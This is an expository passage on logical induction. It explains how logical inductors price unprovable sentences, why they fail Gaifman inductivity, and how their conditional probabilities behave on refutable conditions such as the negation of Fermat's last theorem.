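- **The deductive process is complete for Γ.** It has to rule out every world that Γ rules out, or some theorems would stay below one. It must also rule out no others. Suppose the process listed the theorems of PA*, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. Then the price of "PA is consistent" would tend to one, although PA does not prove it.

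The theory Γ doesn't need to be true. If PA is consistent, it remains consistent with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", because PA cannot prove its own consistency. An inductor over this extended theory assigns probability one in the limit to "PA is inconsistent". Γ also doesn't need to be strong enough to describe computations, though many later theorems in *Logical Induction* require this.

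### A trivial procedure with the same property

As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, the central result also holds for a trivial scheme that fails the logical induction criterion. The scheme assigns every sentence probability zero until its proof appears and probability one afterwards. It has other defects too, so the result alone guarantees little.

The scheme satisfies only half of non-dogmatism. It never becomes certain of an unprovable sentence, but it gives an independent sentence the same probability as a refuted one, so it can't be used to reason about what would follow if an independent sentence were true. The usual formula for a conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition, which here is zero. Garrabrant and colleagues' convention for such cases would give every sentence, including "0=1", probability one conditional on the Gödel sentence. Their shorter 2017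 account gives as one reason to want non-dogmatism that a reasoner can easily condition non-dogmatic beliefs on sentences that no one has yet proved or disproved.

The scheme also keeps a theorem's probability at zero until its proof arrives. Suppose a computer can quickly write out a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, …, but the deductive process takes 1 day, 10 days, 100 days and so on to prove them. On day 7, the scheme gives the seventh theorem probability zero, and keeps it there until day 1,000,000. By Theorem 4.2.1 (Provability Induction), the probability P_n(φ_n) that a logical inductor gives the nth theorem on day n tends to one as n grows, however long the proofs take.

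Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but Γ cannot prove this for all inputs at once. For each input n, Γ can still prove the sentence φ_n, "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2", with a proof that traces the program's full run. A computer can write down φ_n without running the program, so a logical inductor learns the pattern. If it didn't, a trader could wait until φ_n cost less than 1 − ε on day n, buy a share, hold it until the process confirmed φ_n, and repeat. The trader would never risk more than $1 at a time and would gain more than ε in each round. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

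Suppose a certain sequence of far-off digits of π looks random, in that no efficient method predicts it. A logical inductor learns to give each of the ten possible values of a digit a probability close to 10% (Theorem 4.4.2), whereas the trivial scheme gives all ten values probability zero until it has a proof.

### Certainty without proof on finitely many days

The statistician Dennis Lindley coined the name "Cromwell's rule" for the advice never to assign probability zero or one to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. A reasoner who updates by Bayes' theorem can never move away from either extreme, so wrongly assigning one is a permanent mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the corresponding rule for unproved mathematical sentences to Rudolf Carnap.

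A logical inductor may break this rule on any particular day. By Theorem 4.6.1 (Closure under Finite Perturbations), if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. An inductor over PA would therefore remain one if we set every price to zero on day 23, or set the price of "PA is consistent" to $1 on each of the first million days.

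To prove this, suppose some trader exploits the altered market. We copy the trader and run the copy in the original market. The trader's orders may depend on past prices, including those we altered. For instance, it might buy a number of shares each day equal to the price of φ on day 1. An exact copy could then place different orders forever, so we replace every reference to an altered day's price in the copy's formulas with the price from the altered market. After the last altered day, the copy and the original trader place the same orders at the same prices, so the difference between their net worths stays bounded. Since the original trader's losses are bounded and its gains are unbounded, the same is true of the copy, which therefore exploits the original market. The same argument works with the markets swapped.

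Non-dogmatism is compatible with such lapses because it concerns only the limit. The price of an unprovable sentence converges to less than $1, so it can equal $1 on only finitely many days. A logical inductor therefore always recovers from these lapses, whereas a Bayesian reasoner who has reached certainty does not.

Garrabrant and colleagues also use non-dogmatism to prove that no program can put a deadline on convergence for theorems, if Γ can represent computations (Proposition 5.5.1). Suppose such a program existed. Given any sentence φ and margin ε, it would return a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε, provided φ is a theorem. We could then run two searches side by side:

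- Look for a proof of φ.
- Look for a margin ε and a day after the deadline for ε on which φ costs 1 − ε or less.

If φ is provable, the search for a proof succeeds, and the price never misses a deadline. If φ is unprovable, its price converges to a value below one, so it eventually misses the deadline for some margin, and the search for a missed deadline succeeds. If the deadlines were computable, we could run both searches and determine, for any sentence, whether Γ proves it. No program can do this for a theory that represents computations, so the deadlines are not computable.

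### No threshold below one

Every unprovable sentence has a limit below one, but coherence implies that for any number below one, such as 99%, some unprovable sentence has a limit at least that high.

If we add k symbols to the language, b_1 to b_k, each standing for a yes/no claim, there are 2^k possible patterns of answers, such as "b_1 and not b_2 and b_3" when k = 3. Their limiting probabilities add up to one, as with the binary tree in the argument against constant prices, so at least one pattern has a limiting probability of 2^(−k) or less. Γ cannot refute that pattern, because none of the added symbols appear in its axioms. The negation of the pattern is therefore unprovable, yet its limiting probability is at least 1 − 2^(−k).

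With 10 symbols, the negation of the least likely pattern has a limiting probability of at least 99.9%. With 20 symbols, it is above 99.9999%. With enough symbols, the limiting probability of an unprovable sentence can exceed any threshold below one.

PA's language has no spare symbols, but the self-referential sentences used to repair the argument against constant prices can be used instead, because every combination of their truth values is possible. So even someone who could see P∞ itself could recognise the theorems only by distinguishing a limit of exactly one from limits arbitrarily close to one.

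### Simple sentences stay further from certainty

Unprovable sentences can have limiting probabilities as close to one as we like, but only complicated sentences can come very close. Complexity here means prefix complexity, written κ(φ). This is roughly the number of bits in the shortest program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer print φ, where no program may be the beginning of another. That restriction ensures that the numbers 2^(−κ(φ)) sum to at most one over all sentences.

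By Theorem 4.6.4 (Occam Bounds), there is a constant C > 0 such that for every sentence φ:

- If Γ does not refute φ, then P∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ)).
- If Γ does not prove φ, then P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C · 2^(−κ(φ)).

Most patterns of a million yes/no symbols take about a million bits to describe, so the theorem guarantees them only a minute probability. But a program of perhaps a few hundred bits can print the pattern in which every answer is "yes", so the theorem guarantees that pattern a far higher probability. The theorem is named after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses.

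This theorem and the next both rely on a lemma about families of traders (Lemma G.1.1). Suppose a single efficient program could write out the strategies of traders T^1, T^2, T^3, …, where each T^k makes no trades before day k, never risks more than $1, and at some point has a plausible net worth of at least k dollars. No single trader needs to exploit the market, since T^k's gains may stop at k dollars, but a combination of them would. It consists of half of T^2, a quarter of T^8, an eighth of T^24, and in general trader number j · 2^j scaled down by a factor of 2^j. Its total losses are at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. For every j, the scaled-down trader number j · 2^j is at some point worth at least j dollars in some plausible world, so the combination is worth at least j − 1 dollars there even if all the other traders lose everything. The combination's plausible gains are therefore unbounded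 while its losses are bounded, so no such family of traders can exist against a logical inductor.

To prove the Occam bounds, Garrabrant and colleagues construct a family of traders in which T^k buys up to k + 1 shares of any sentence φ whose price is below 2^(−κ(φ))/(k+1). It spends at most 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars on φ, and so at most $1 on all sentences together. No program can compute κ(φ), because a shorter program for φ may always turn up later, so the trader uses the shortest program found so far. The resulting estimate of κ(φ) can only be too high, which lowers the amount the trader may spend on φ and keeps it within its budget.

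Suppose that no constant C satisfies the lower bound. Then for every k, some sentence φ that Γ does not refute has a limiting probability below 2^(−κ(φ))/(2k+2), and T^k eventually buys its full k + 1 shares of φ. In a plausible world where φ is true, T^k is worth at least k dollars after costs. The lemma rules out such a family of traders, so some C must satisfy the bound. The upper bound follows by applying the lower bound to the negation of φ, whose complexity is almost the same.

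Theorem 4.6.2 is a special case, because every sentence has finite complexity and hence a positive margin. But the proof of the bound is by contradiction and gives no value for C, which also varies between inductors, so we can't use the bound to calculate how far below one the probability of a particular unprovable sentence will stay.

### Infinitely many axioms at once

Non-dogmatism for single sentences doesn't guarantee that an inductor gives a whole theory positive probability in the limit. Let Γ contain only the axioms of first-order logic, in a language with an uninterpreted symbol "∈". ZFC, the standard theory of sets, has infinitely many axioms about "∈". If the inductor's limit made these axioms independent, each with probability 1/2, the first ten would all be true with probability 1/1,024, and the first hundred with probability about 10^(−30). Every finite collection of axioms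 would have positive probability, but all of them together would have probability zero.

Theorem 4.6.3 (Uniform Non-Dogmatism) applies to any list of sentences that a computer can produce and that is consistent, as a whole, with Γ. For each such list, there is a single number ε > 0 such that every sentence on the list has a limiting probability of at least ε. If ZFC is consistent, the theorem applies to the list whose n-th sentence is "the first n axioms of ZFC are all true". The limiting probability of the n-th sentence falls or stays level as n grows, but never drops below ε. P∞ therefore gives a probability of at least ε to the completions in which "∈" obeys every axiom of ZFC.

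The proof uses the same lemma with a simpler family of traders. T^k buys sentences from the list when they cost less than 1/(k+1) dollars, and stops when it has bought k + 1 shares in total, so it spends at most $1. The proof arranges the list so that each sentence comes up infinitely often. If no single ε worked for the whole list, then for every k some sentence would have a limiting price below 1/(2k+2), and T^k would eventually complete its purchases. The whole list is consistent with Γ, so even if T^k holds shares in several sentences, some world that makes them all true is plausible every day. In that world, T^k would be worth at least k dollars after costs, which contradicts the lemma.

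This property separates logical inductors from the best-known idealised method of prediction. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting a sequence of bits by considering every program that could produce it and giving more weight to shorter programs. The resulting weights form a universal semimeasure. If new yes/no symbols stand for the bits, P∞ gives every finite string at least a fixed fraction of the weight that the semimeasure gives it (Theorem 4.6.5). No fixed fraction works with the roles of P∞ and the semimeasure swapped (Theorem 4.6.6), and the proof of this uses uniform non-dogmatism.

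Consider an infinite string with one bit for each computer program. The bit must be 1 if the program outputs 1 and 0 if it outputs 0. Otherwise, it can be either. A computer can list these requirements by running all the programs in parallel, and the requirements are consistent, so P∞ gives positive probability to the set of strings that satisfy them all. The semimeasure gives this set probability zero. If it gave the set positive probability, a program could compute one of the strings by a form of weighted majority vote, but it is known that no program can compute any of them.

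The same difference appears with the axioms of arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues consider fixing an order for all sentences, treating their truth values as a string of bits, and conditioning a universal semimeasure on one more axiom of PA each day. The semimeasure's probability for the growing list of axioms tends to zero, so the conditional probabilities may not be well behaved. A logical inductor that starts from pure logic keeps the probability of the same list above a fixed positive number.

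## Why true but unprovable sentences stay below probability one

A logical inductor's limiting probabilities depend on what its axioms prove, and some true sentences can't be proved from them. If PA proves only truths, then "PA is consistent" is true but independent of PA, so an inductor over PA gives it a limiting probability strictly between zero and one. Suppose again that the limit is 80%.

### Near certainty about every finite search

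Let "PA is consistent up to k" mean that no proof of a contradiction from PA has k or fewer symbols. A finite calculation settles this for any given k, so each of these bounded claims is a theorem and has limiting probability one.

Theorem 4.9.2 (Belief in Finitistic Consistency) shows that the inductor doesn't have to wait for those proofs. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability that the inductor gives on day n to "PA is consistent up to f(n)" tends to one. This follows from provability induction, because every sentence in the sequence is a theorem and a computer can write each one down quickly, using the program for f instead of the number f(n). If f(n) is 2^(2^n), the sentence for day 10 covers every proof of up to 2^1024 symbols, a number with 309 digits.

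Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a program that tries a new method of finding a contradiction in PA for each input n. For large enough n, the inductor gives the n-th attempt a low probability of success by day n, even if the attempt would run for longer than the age of the universe. Theorem 4.9.3 extends the result to other consistent theories, including ones stronger than Γ. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor over PA eventually gives a high probability to ZFC having no proof of a contradiction within f(n) symbols, because PA can carry out those finite checks.

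None of this raises the probability of "PA is consistent" above 80%. The full sentence implies every bounded claim, so coherence requires each bounded claim to be at least as probable as the full sentence, but it allows the full sentence to be less probable than the bounded claims.

### Worlds with extra numbers

The other 20% belongs to completions of PA that contain the sentence "PA is inconsistent". Each describes a structure that satisfies all the axioms of PA but in which some number codes a proof of 0=1. That number must be nonstandard, meaning larger than every ordinary number 0, 1, 2 and so on, because PA proves of each ordinary number that it codes no such proof. The "proof" it codes has a nonstandard length, so nobody could write it out.

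*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) gives a simplified picture of such a structure. It places a second line of objects, endless in both directions, alongside the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, …, and adding one moves a step along either line. A property B holds for every object except one on the second line. Then B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on are all true, but "for every x, B(x)" is false. This picture leaves out addition and multiplication, and nonstandard models of PA are more complicated, but they can also contain exceptions outside the ordinary numbers.

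PA's axioms do not exclude the extra numbers, and no computable list of further axioms would either. An inductor therefore never receives a theorem that rules them out.

### What confirmed instances achieve

Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that belief in a generalisation "for every x, ψ(x)" should approach certainty as the reasoner works through all of its instances. Garrabrant and colleagues call this Gaifman inductivity and state it for Π1 sentences, which are generalisations whose instances a computer can check. "PA is consistent" is a Π1 sentence whose instances are "0 does not code a proof of 0=1", "1 does not code a proof of 0=1" and so on.

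A logical inductor over PA is not Gaifman inductive. Suppose a true but unprovable generalisation has a limiting probability of 80%, and each of its instances is a theorem. The instances already have limiting probability one, so conditioning on any number of them leaves the generalisation at 80%. Gaifman inductivity would require the generalisation to have probability one, which contradicts non-dogmatism because the sentence is unprovable.

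Instances can matter more when the axioms don't settle them. Hutter and colleagues use the philosophers' example of black ravens. Suppose we number the ravens and add to PA's language a symbol B for "is black", which none of the axioms restrict. Let the limiting probabilities be as follows:

- 30% for worlds where every raven is black;
- 10% for worlds where every raven with an ordinary number is black, but one with a nonstandard number is not;
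- 60% for worlds where some raven with an ordinary number is not black.

Each black raven rules out some of the last group. If, say, 60%/(n+1) of it remains after n black ravens, conditioning on what we have seen gives these probabilities:

| Ravens checked, all black | The next one is black | All ravens are black |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 86% | 43% |
| 9 | 98.8% | 65% |
| 99 | 99.99% | 73.9% |
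| 999 | over 99.999% | 74.9% |

The last column tends to 30/(30 + 10), or 75%. The evidence never rules out any of the 10%, because nobody will ever check a raven with a nonstandard number.

The same thing happens in general, as a short proof shows. Suppose Γ, all the instances ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2), … and the negation of the generalisation are jointly consistent. A proof can use only finitely many instances, so this amounts to saying that no finite number of instances is enough for Γ to prove the generalisation. Let u be the limiting probability of the generalisation, and let r_n be the limiting probability that ψ(0) to ψ(n) all hold but the generalisation fails. The generalisation implies its instances, so ψ(0) to ψ(n) hold together with probability u + r_n. Dividing u by the probability of this condition gives

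P∞(for every x, ψ(x) | ψ(0) and … and ψ(n)) = u / (u + r_n).

The claims whose probabilities are r_n form a computable list, and the whole list is consistent with Γ. By uniform non-dogmatism, there is therefore a single ε > 0 such that r_n is at least ε for every n. Since u + r_n is at most one, the conditional probability never exceeds 1 − ε, however many instances we add.

The formula also explains the success in the middle column. As n grows, u + r_n falls towards a value that is at least ε. The probability of the next instance given the earlier ones is the ratio (u + r_{n+1}) / (u + r_n), so it tends to one. The same holds for the next million instances together. As it is conditioned on more black ravens, an inductor's limit therefore assigns a probability approaching one to the next million ravens being black, but not to all ravens being black.

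This is much better than a prior (a starting assignment of probabilities) that treats each raven as a separate coin toss. Hutter and colleagues calculate that such a prior still gives the next raven a 50% chance of being black after any number of black ones. It also gives probability one to the claim that some raven isn't black, and no run of black ravens can change that.

### Why a computable reasoner cannot do better

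Garrabrant and colleagues state that no method can be computably approximable, coherent in the limit and Gaifman inductive at once. A method is computably approximable if a program can produce a sequence of probabilities that converges to the method's final probabilities, as a logical inductor's prices do.

In 2013, Abram Demski argued for a stronger form of Gaifman's condition, which covers every generalisation, including those whose instances no computer can check. He did so after Laurent (2013), in *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*, pointed a mailing list to Hutter's work. For a coherent reasoner over PA, Demski's argument is as follows.

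1. PA proves every true equation between particular numbers, such as 2+3=5, and refutes every false one. These all get the right probability, one or zero.
2. Next come sentences with one "there is" or "for every". A true "there is" sentence follows from an example, so it gets probability one. A true "for every" sentence has only instances of probability one, so Gaifman's condition gives it probability one too. False sentences have true negations, so they get zero.
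3. The instances of a sentence with two such quantifiers have one quantifier each, so they already have the right probabilities. Repeating step 2 gives the right answer for the longer sentence.
4. Continuing in this way, every true sentence of arithmetic gets probability one and every false one gets zero.

No program can compute approximations that converge to one for every true sentence and to zero for every false one. If one did, Gödel's diagonal lemma would yield a sentence that is true exactly when its own approximations do not converge to one. If that sentence is true, its approximations converge to one, which makes it false. If it is false, they converge to zero, which makes it true.

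The claim in *Logical Induction* concerns only Π1 sentences, so it needs a finer argument. Suppose a computable market has a coherent limit over PA that gives every true Π1 sentence probability one. A sentence's settling day is the first day after which its price stays within ¼ of that day's price. Every sentence has a settling day because prices converge. The diagonal lemma yields a sentence χ that is true exactly when its price on its settling day is below ½.

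Suppose the settling day of χ is day 40. Then "after day 40, the price of χ never differs from its day-40 price by more than ¼" is a true Π1 sentence, so it has probability one. PA can verify by calculation that no earlier day qualifies and can compute the price on day 40, so PA together with that Π1 sentence proves or refutes χ. If χ is true, its price must therefore tend to one by coherence, but the price is below ½ on day 40 and never rises above ¾ afterwards. If χ is false, its price must tend to zero, but the price is at least ½ on day 40 and never falls below ¼ afterwards. Both cases are impossible, so no such market exists.

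### Sawin and Demski's theorem

Relaxing coherence to keep Gaifman inductivity creates another problem, as Will Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 (publication announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report*, 2014). If a computable method converges to certainty about every true Π1 sentence and has some plausible coherence properties, it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π2 sentences. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where a computer can check the rest for any particular x and y. The twin prime conjecture, that above every number there is a pair of primes that differ by two, has this form.

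We can derive this conclusion with the diagonal lemma. The steps below reconstruct Sawin and Demski's argument in different words. Let π be a sentence equivalent to "for every day, there is a later day on which the price of π is 1% or less".

1. Suppose π is false. Then from some day N onwards, the price of π is always above 1%.
2. "From day N onwards, the price of π is always above 1%" is then a true Π1 sentence, so its probability tends to one.
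3. That sentence contradicts π. The probabilities of two contradictory sentences can add up to at most one in the limit, so the price of π tends to zero. But by step 1 it stays above 1%.
4. So π is true. Its price is therefore 1% or less on infinitely many days, and if the price converges, its limit is at most 1%.

Replacing 1% with one in a billion adds only a few symbols to π, so even a short true sentence can end up with a tiny probability. The derivation uses coherence only in step 3, and only for two sentences that contradict each other. Step 2 fails for a logical inductor, because its probability for a true Π1 sentence that PA can't prove doesn't have to reach one in the limit.

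### The opposite choice

Hutter and colleagues keep Gaifman's condition in full and give up computability. They consider only what they call separating models, where any property the language can express that fails for some object also fails for an object the language can name. In such a model, if every raven with a name such as 0, 1 or 2 is black, then all ravens are black, so there can't be exceptions only among the nonstandard numbers.

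Hutter and colleagues list all the sentences that have a separating model, pick one such model for each, and give the i-th model on the list the weight 1/(i(i+1)). The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to one. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true. In the formula for confirmed instances, r_n now tends to zero, so the probability of the generalisation tends to one. They also prove, as a converse, that any prior that can confirm every generalisation that has a separating model must satisfy Gaifman's condition and give each sentence with a separating model a positive probability.

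Such a prior can't be non-dogmatic in the sense that applies to logical inductors, because it gives "PA is inconsistent" probability zero conditional on the axioms of PA, although PA doesn't refute that sentence. In the mailing-list thread that Laurent began, Hutter confirmed that conditioning on these axioms gives probability one to every arithmetic sentence that is true of the ordinary numbers, including Gödel's. No program can even approximate these probabilities in the limit, by the argument from the diagonal lemma. Hutter accepted this limitation and noted that Solomonoff's method of prediction, which is also uncomputable, can at least be approximated in the limit.

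The guarantee also depends on which objects the language can name. If we add an operator meaning "the one object such that …", then "the one raven that is not black" can name a nonstandard raven. Hutter and colleagues show that models with such an exception then count as separating, and that observing ravens 0, 1, 2, … no longer confirms that all ravens are black, even in the limit. They avoid this by leaving the operator out of their logic.

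### Which property to give up

Demski concluded that Gaifman's condition seemed useless for describing uncertainty about mathematics. Hutter answered that his prior models induction from evidence, not doubt about true but unprovable sentences. In his view, someone unsure whether 1+1=2 should treat the Peano axioms as hypotheses and particular sums as data, and the probability of the axioms will then tend to one. He regarded the prior as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate, and thought these methods should preserve Gaifman's condition at least for hypotheses of practical interest.

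Failing the condition does little harm to a logical inductor's predictions when they have a deadline, but it matters when an outcome depends on an unlimited future. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in PA, and we will lose $100 if it ever finds one. If we assign 80% probability to PA being consistent, the expected loss is $20, so we would pay $10 for insurance that never pays out if PA is consistent. If the policy covered only the first f(n) steps, an inductor would eventually value it at almost nothing. Using Hutter's prior, we would reject both policies, but nobody can calculate its probabilities.

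For a reasoner that has to run on a computer, even one with unlimited time, giving up Gaifman inductivity seems the better choice. Keeping it would mean giving up some coherence, and by Sawin and Demski's theorem, the reasoner could then become almost certain that a true sentence is false. That is a worse error than staying at 80% probability on a true sentence. A commenter on *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* thought the coherence condition proposed there would lead to this kind of disbelief, and took that as a sign that the condition needed changing.

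Anyone who is sure that PA is consistent can switch to an inductor over PA*, which adds "PA is consistent" to PA as an axiom. But if PA* proves only truths, "PA* is consistent" is true but unprovable in PA*, so its probability stays below one. Adding that sentence as an axiom gives a new theory with the same problem. By Gödel's theorem, any computable list of true axioms that includes PA's leaves some true sentence unprovable.

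## Conditional probabilities when the condition is refutable

Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^k + b^k = c^k for any whole number k above two. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994 with methods that can be formalised in ZFC. Let ψ be the sentence "Fermat's last theorem is false". What probabilities does a logical inductor over ZFC assign, in the limit, to other sentences conditional on ψ?

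When a condition is consistent with the axioms, the conditional prices form a logical inductor over the axioms plus the condition. This follows from Theorem 4.7.2 (Closure under Conditioning), which we call the closure theorem. The result for unconditional probabilities then applies to that inductor, so a sentence's conditional probability converges to one exactly when the axioms and the condition together prove the sentence. This criterion does not cover ψ, because ZFC refutes ψ, and so ZFC plus ψ proves every sentence.

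Garrabrant and colleagues imagine asking a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. The mathematician would have answered that some elliptic curves (curves given by a certain kind of cubic equation) are not modular, meaning that they lack a certain symmetry property. Ken Ribet had shown in 1986 that any counterexample to Fermat would yield such a curve, and Wiles later proved the theorem by showing that no such curve exists. Since a contradiction implies everything, a logician can now answer just as correctly that 1=2 would follow, but the first answer seems more sensible. Philosophers call such questions counterpossible, and answering them reasonably is the sixteenth of seventeen properties that Garrabrant and colleagues list for a good reasoner. They claim the first twelve for logical inductors and call the case of the sixteenth "interesting but unclear".

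### Why the closure theorem is empty here

ZFC plus ψ, like any inconsistent theory, eventually has no plausible worlds left, so no trader can exploit any prices. The last plausible worlds disappear once the deductive process has proved Fermat's last theorem.

A market that forever prices "1+1=3" at 99 cents and "1+1=2" at one cent is thus a logical inductor over ZFC plus ψ. The closure theorem still holds for ψ, but it shows only that the conditional prices form a logical inductor over ZFC plus ψ, which is true of every market.

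### Two prices that both go to zero

The conditional probability P_n(φ | ψ) is P_n(φ and ψ) divided by P_n(ψ). When ZFC refutes ψ, it also refutes "φ and ψ", so both probabilities tend to zero, which does not determine how their quotient behaves. The quotient stays at 25% if P_n(φ and ψ) is always a quarter of P_n(ψ), but it has no limit if it alternates between 20% and 80%.

Traders may not prevent this, even when φ is a theorem such as "1+1=2". Suppose ψ has been refuted but still costs one cent, while the equivalent sentence "φ and ψ" costs a quarter of a cent. A trader can buy "φ and ψ" and sell ψ for a riskless gain of three quarters of a cent, but selling ψ alone gains a whole cent, also without risk.

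Suppose a trader can trade s_n shares on day n. If it sells ψ every day after ψ is refuted, it gains the sum of s_n · P_n(ψ) over those days, so this sum must be finite for a logical inductor. A trader who exploits the mismatch between the two prices whose quotient is the conditional probability gains at most s_n · P_n(ψ) a day, so its total gain is also finite, whatever the value of the quotient. The argument that a theorem's price converges to one therefore does not show that its conditional probability converges to any value.

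The larger the order a trader can write down, the smaller the two prices must become. Appendix A.2 of *Logical Induction* allows a trader's formula to use multiplication and to define variables line by line and reuse them. A trader can therefore start with 2 and square the previous line each time, giving 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The tenth line is 2^512, a number with 155 digits. A trader has time to write polynomially many lines, so its order on day n can reach about 2^(2^(n^c)) shares for any fixed c. No formula can produce a much larger order, because once the largest number so far is at least two, no permitted operation can give more than its square. After ψ is refuted, its price must shrink faster than any such order can grow.

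### An inductor with absurd conditional beliefs

So far, this shows only that one argument fails. But badly behaved inductors do exist, as a construction that is not in *Logical Induction* shows. Take any logical inductor over ZFC, and let N be a day by which the deductive process has ruled out ψ. From day N onwards, change two prices and leave all the others alone:

- Set the price of ψ to q_n = 2^(−2^(2^n)).
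- Set the price of "1+1=2 and ψ" to q_n/10.

The prices are still computable, and from day N the inductor gives "1+1=2" a probability of 10% given ψ.

The altered market is still a logical inductor. If some efficiently computable trader exploited it, we could build a modified copy of that trader that exploits the original market, which is impossible because the original market is a logical inductor. The copy differs from the trader in two ways.

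First, it stops trading the two altered sentences on day N. By then they are worthless in every plausible world, so on day n the trader gains or loses at most its order times q_n on them. Its order is at most about 2^(2^(n^c)) for some c. Since 2^n outgrows n^c, these amounts have a finite sum over all days, so leaving them out changes the trader's worth by a bounded amount.

Second, the trader's other orders may depend on the altered prices, so the copy needs values for them. Writing q_i by repeated squaring takes about 2^i lines, so on day n the copy has time to write out the altered prices only up to about day d · log₂ n, for a fixed d that we choose. It replaces the later prices, which are each below about 2^(−2^(n^d)), with zero. The trader's formula can magnify a small change in a price by at most a factor of the form 2^(2^(n^c)), so the resulting errors also have a finite sum if d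 is large enough. The copy's net worth therefore stays within a fixed distance of the trader's, and the copy exploits the original market.

The same proof works if we replace 1/10 with any fraction that a computer can compute quickly. The fraction can even change from day to day, so the conditional probability of "1+1=2" can alternate between 20% and 80% forever. We can also treat many sentences at once and make the inductor assign 99% probability to "1+1=3" given ψ.

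The logical induction criterion also permits sensible beliefs. We could instead set each fraction to the last conditional probability before day N. If the inductor had become 98% sure by then that non-modular elliptic curves would exist if Fermat's last theorem were false, it would stay 98% sure forever.

In an online discussion of logical induction, a reader suggested that if the price of ψ reaches zero only in the limit, we could avoid the problem by conditioning on ψ at every finite time and perhaps taking the limit of the results. Someone replied, without giving a reason, that they would be surprised if this worked. The construction supports this doubt, since the altered prices are always above zero and yet the limit can be absurd or fail to exist. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues describe could still behave better than the criterion requires. The reader did not know whether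 that algorithm ever prices ψ at exactly zero, and thought this might depend on the order in which it lists traders and fractions.

### The value one is a convention

If P_n(ψ) is zero, the quotient is undefined, so Garrabrant and colleagues set P_n(φ | ψ) to one for every φ. They call this nonstandard but convenient for their theorems and proofs. They write that readers may ignore these cases or justify the value by the principle that anything follows from a contradiction.

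That justification doesn't fit every case, because a sentence can have a price of zero without having been refuted. The market constructed in the paper has only finitely many prices above zero on any day, so on day 1 it prices nearly every sentence at zero, including most theorems. Given any of these sentences, it assigns 100% to both "0=1" and the negation of "0=1".

The logical induction criterion neither guarantees nor rules out that the main result about theorems extends to a refutable condition ψ. ZFC plus ψ proves every sentence, so "probability one exactly when provable" would require every conditional probability given ψ to tend to one. We can alter an inductor to assign probability zero to ψ, and to every sentence of the form "φ and ψ", from day N onwards. A simpler version of the same proof shows that it remains a logical inductor. Its conditional probabilities given ψ are then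 all one, so the equivalence holds, but only because of the convention. The equivalence fails for the inductor whose conditional probability for "1+1=2" stays at 10%.

### Before the refutation arrives

Until the deductive process proves Fermat's last theorem, some plausible worlds make ψ true, and the inductor's beliefs have to allow for them. Garrabrant and colleagues expect that if the proof takes a long time, the inductor's beliefs about what would follow from ψ are likely to be reasonable in the meantime, but they say they have no guarantee of this. The criterion alone can't guarantee it for a single condition, because only finitely many days precede the refutation, and a logical inductor still satisfies the criterion if we change its prices on finitely many days.

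*Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*, an online essay that left its own definition unfinished, suggests why inductors that have run for only a short time often give intuitively correct answers. If the condition is "closer" to a consequence than to the axioms, a proof linking the two is likely to turn up before the refutation does. Fermat's last theorem fits this pattern, since Ribet linked it to elliptic curves eight years before Wiles proved it.

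The criterion does give some protection for an infinite sequence of conditions. Take a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2. Let ψ_n be "on input n, the output is 3", and suppose the deductive process always needs more than n days to refute ψ_n. The price of ψ_n on day n tends to zero by provability induction. Let φ_n be "on input n, the output is odd". The implication from ψ_n to φ_n has a short proof, which the deductive process finds by day n for large enough n.

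1. A trader buys n shares of ψ_n on day n if they cost less than 1/n³ each. It spends at most 1/n² dollars that day and less than $2 in total. A world in which ψ_n is true is still plausible on day n, and there the new shares are worth n dollars. If this happened on infinitely many days, the trader would exploit the market. Allowing for a gradual switch, the price of ψ_n is therefore at least 1/(2n³) from some day on.
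2. Another trader buys n⁴ shares of "φ_n and ψ_n" and sells n⁴ shares of ψ_n if ψ_n costs more by a margin above 1/n⁴. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the trader risks nothing. With a gradual switch, it gains at least $2 whenever the margin reaches 2/n⁴, so the margin stays below that from some day on.
3. The conditional probability P_n(φ_n | ψ_n) falls short of one by the margin divided by the price of ψ_n. This is at most 4/n, which tends to zero.

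If these bounds applied by day 1,000, they would put the conditional probability at 99.6% or more that day. A similar trader drives the probability of "the output is 4" given that the output is 3 to zero. So although ZFC plus ψ_n proves every sentence, the inductor does not assign high probability to every sentence given ψ_n.

This protection covers only consequences that the deductive process has already proved. *Counterfactual Induction*, an online essay that proposes a variant of the framework for impossible conditions, explains why other consequences are harder to protect. An inductor learns to give very low prices to a sequence of false sentences long before the deductive process refutes them, and traders can then cheaply distort the probabilities conditional on those sentences. If ψ_n costs one millionth of a dollar, raising the price of "φ_n and ψ_n" from 0.2 to 0.8 millionths raises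 the conditional probability of φ_n given ψ_n from 20% to 80%. A trader who corrects this error by selling "φ_n and ψ_n" gains less than a millionth of a dollar per share, but risks far more than that in worlds where φ_n and ψ_n are both true.

### Other ways to answer counterpossible questions

Garrabrant and colleagues cite an argument by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein that decision-making depends on such questions. A deterministic agent that compares actions a, b and c will take only one of them. To evaluate the other two, it has to work out what would happen if its program produced an output that it does not produce. If the program's output can be proved from the axioms, those conditions are refutable.

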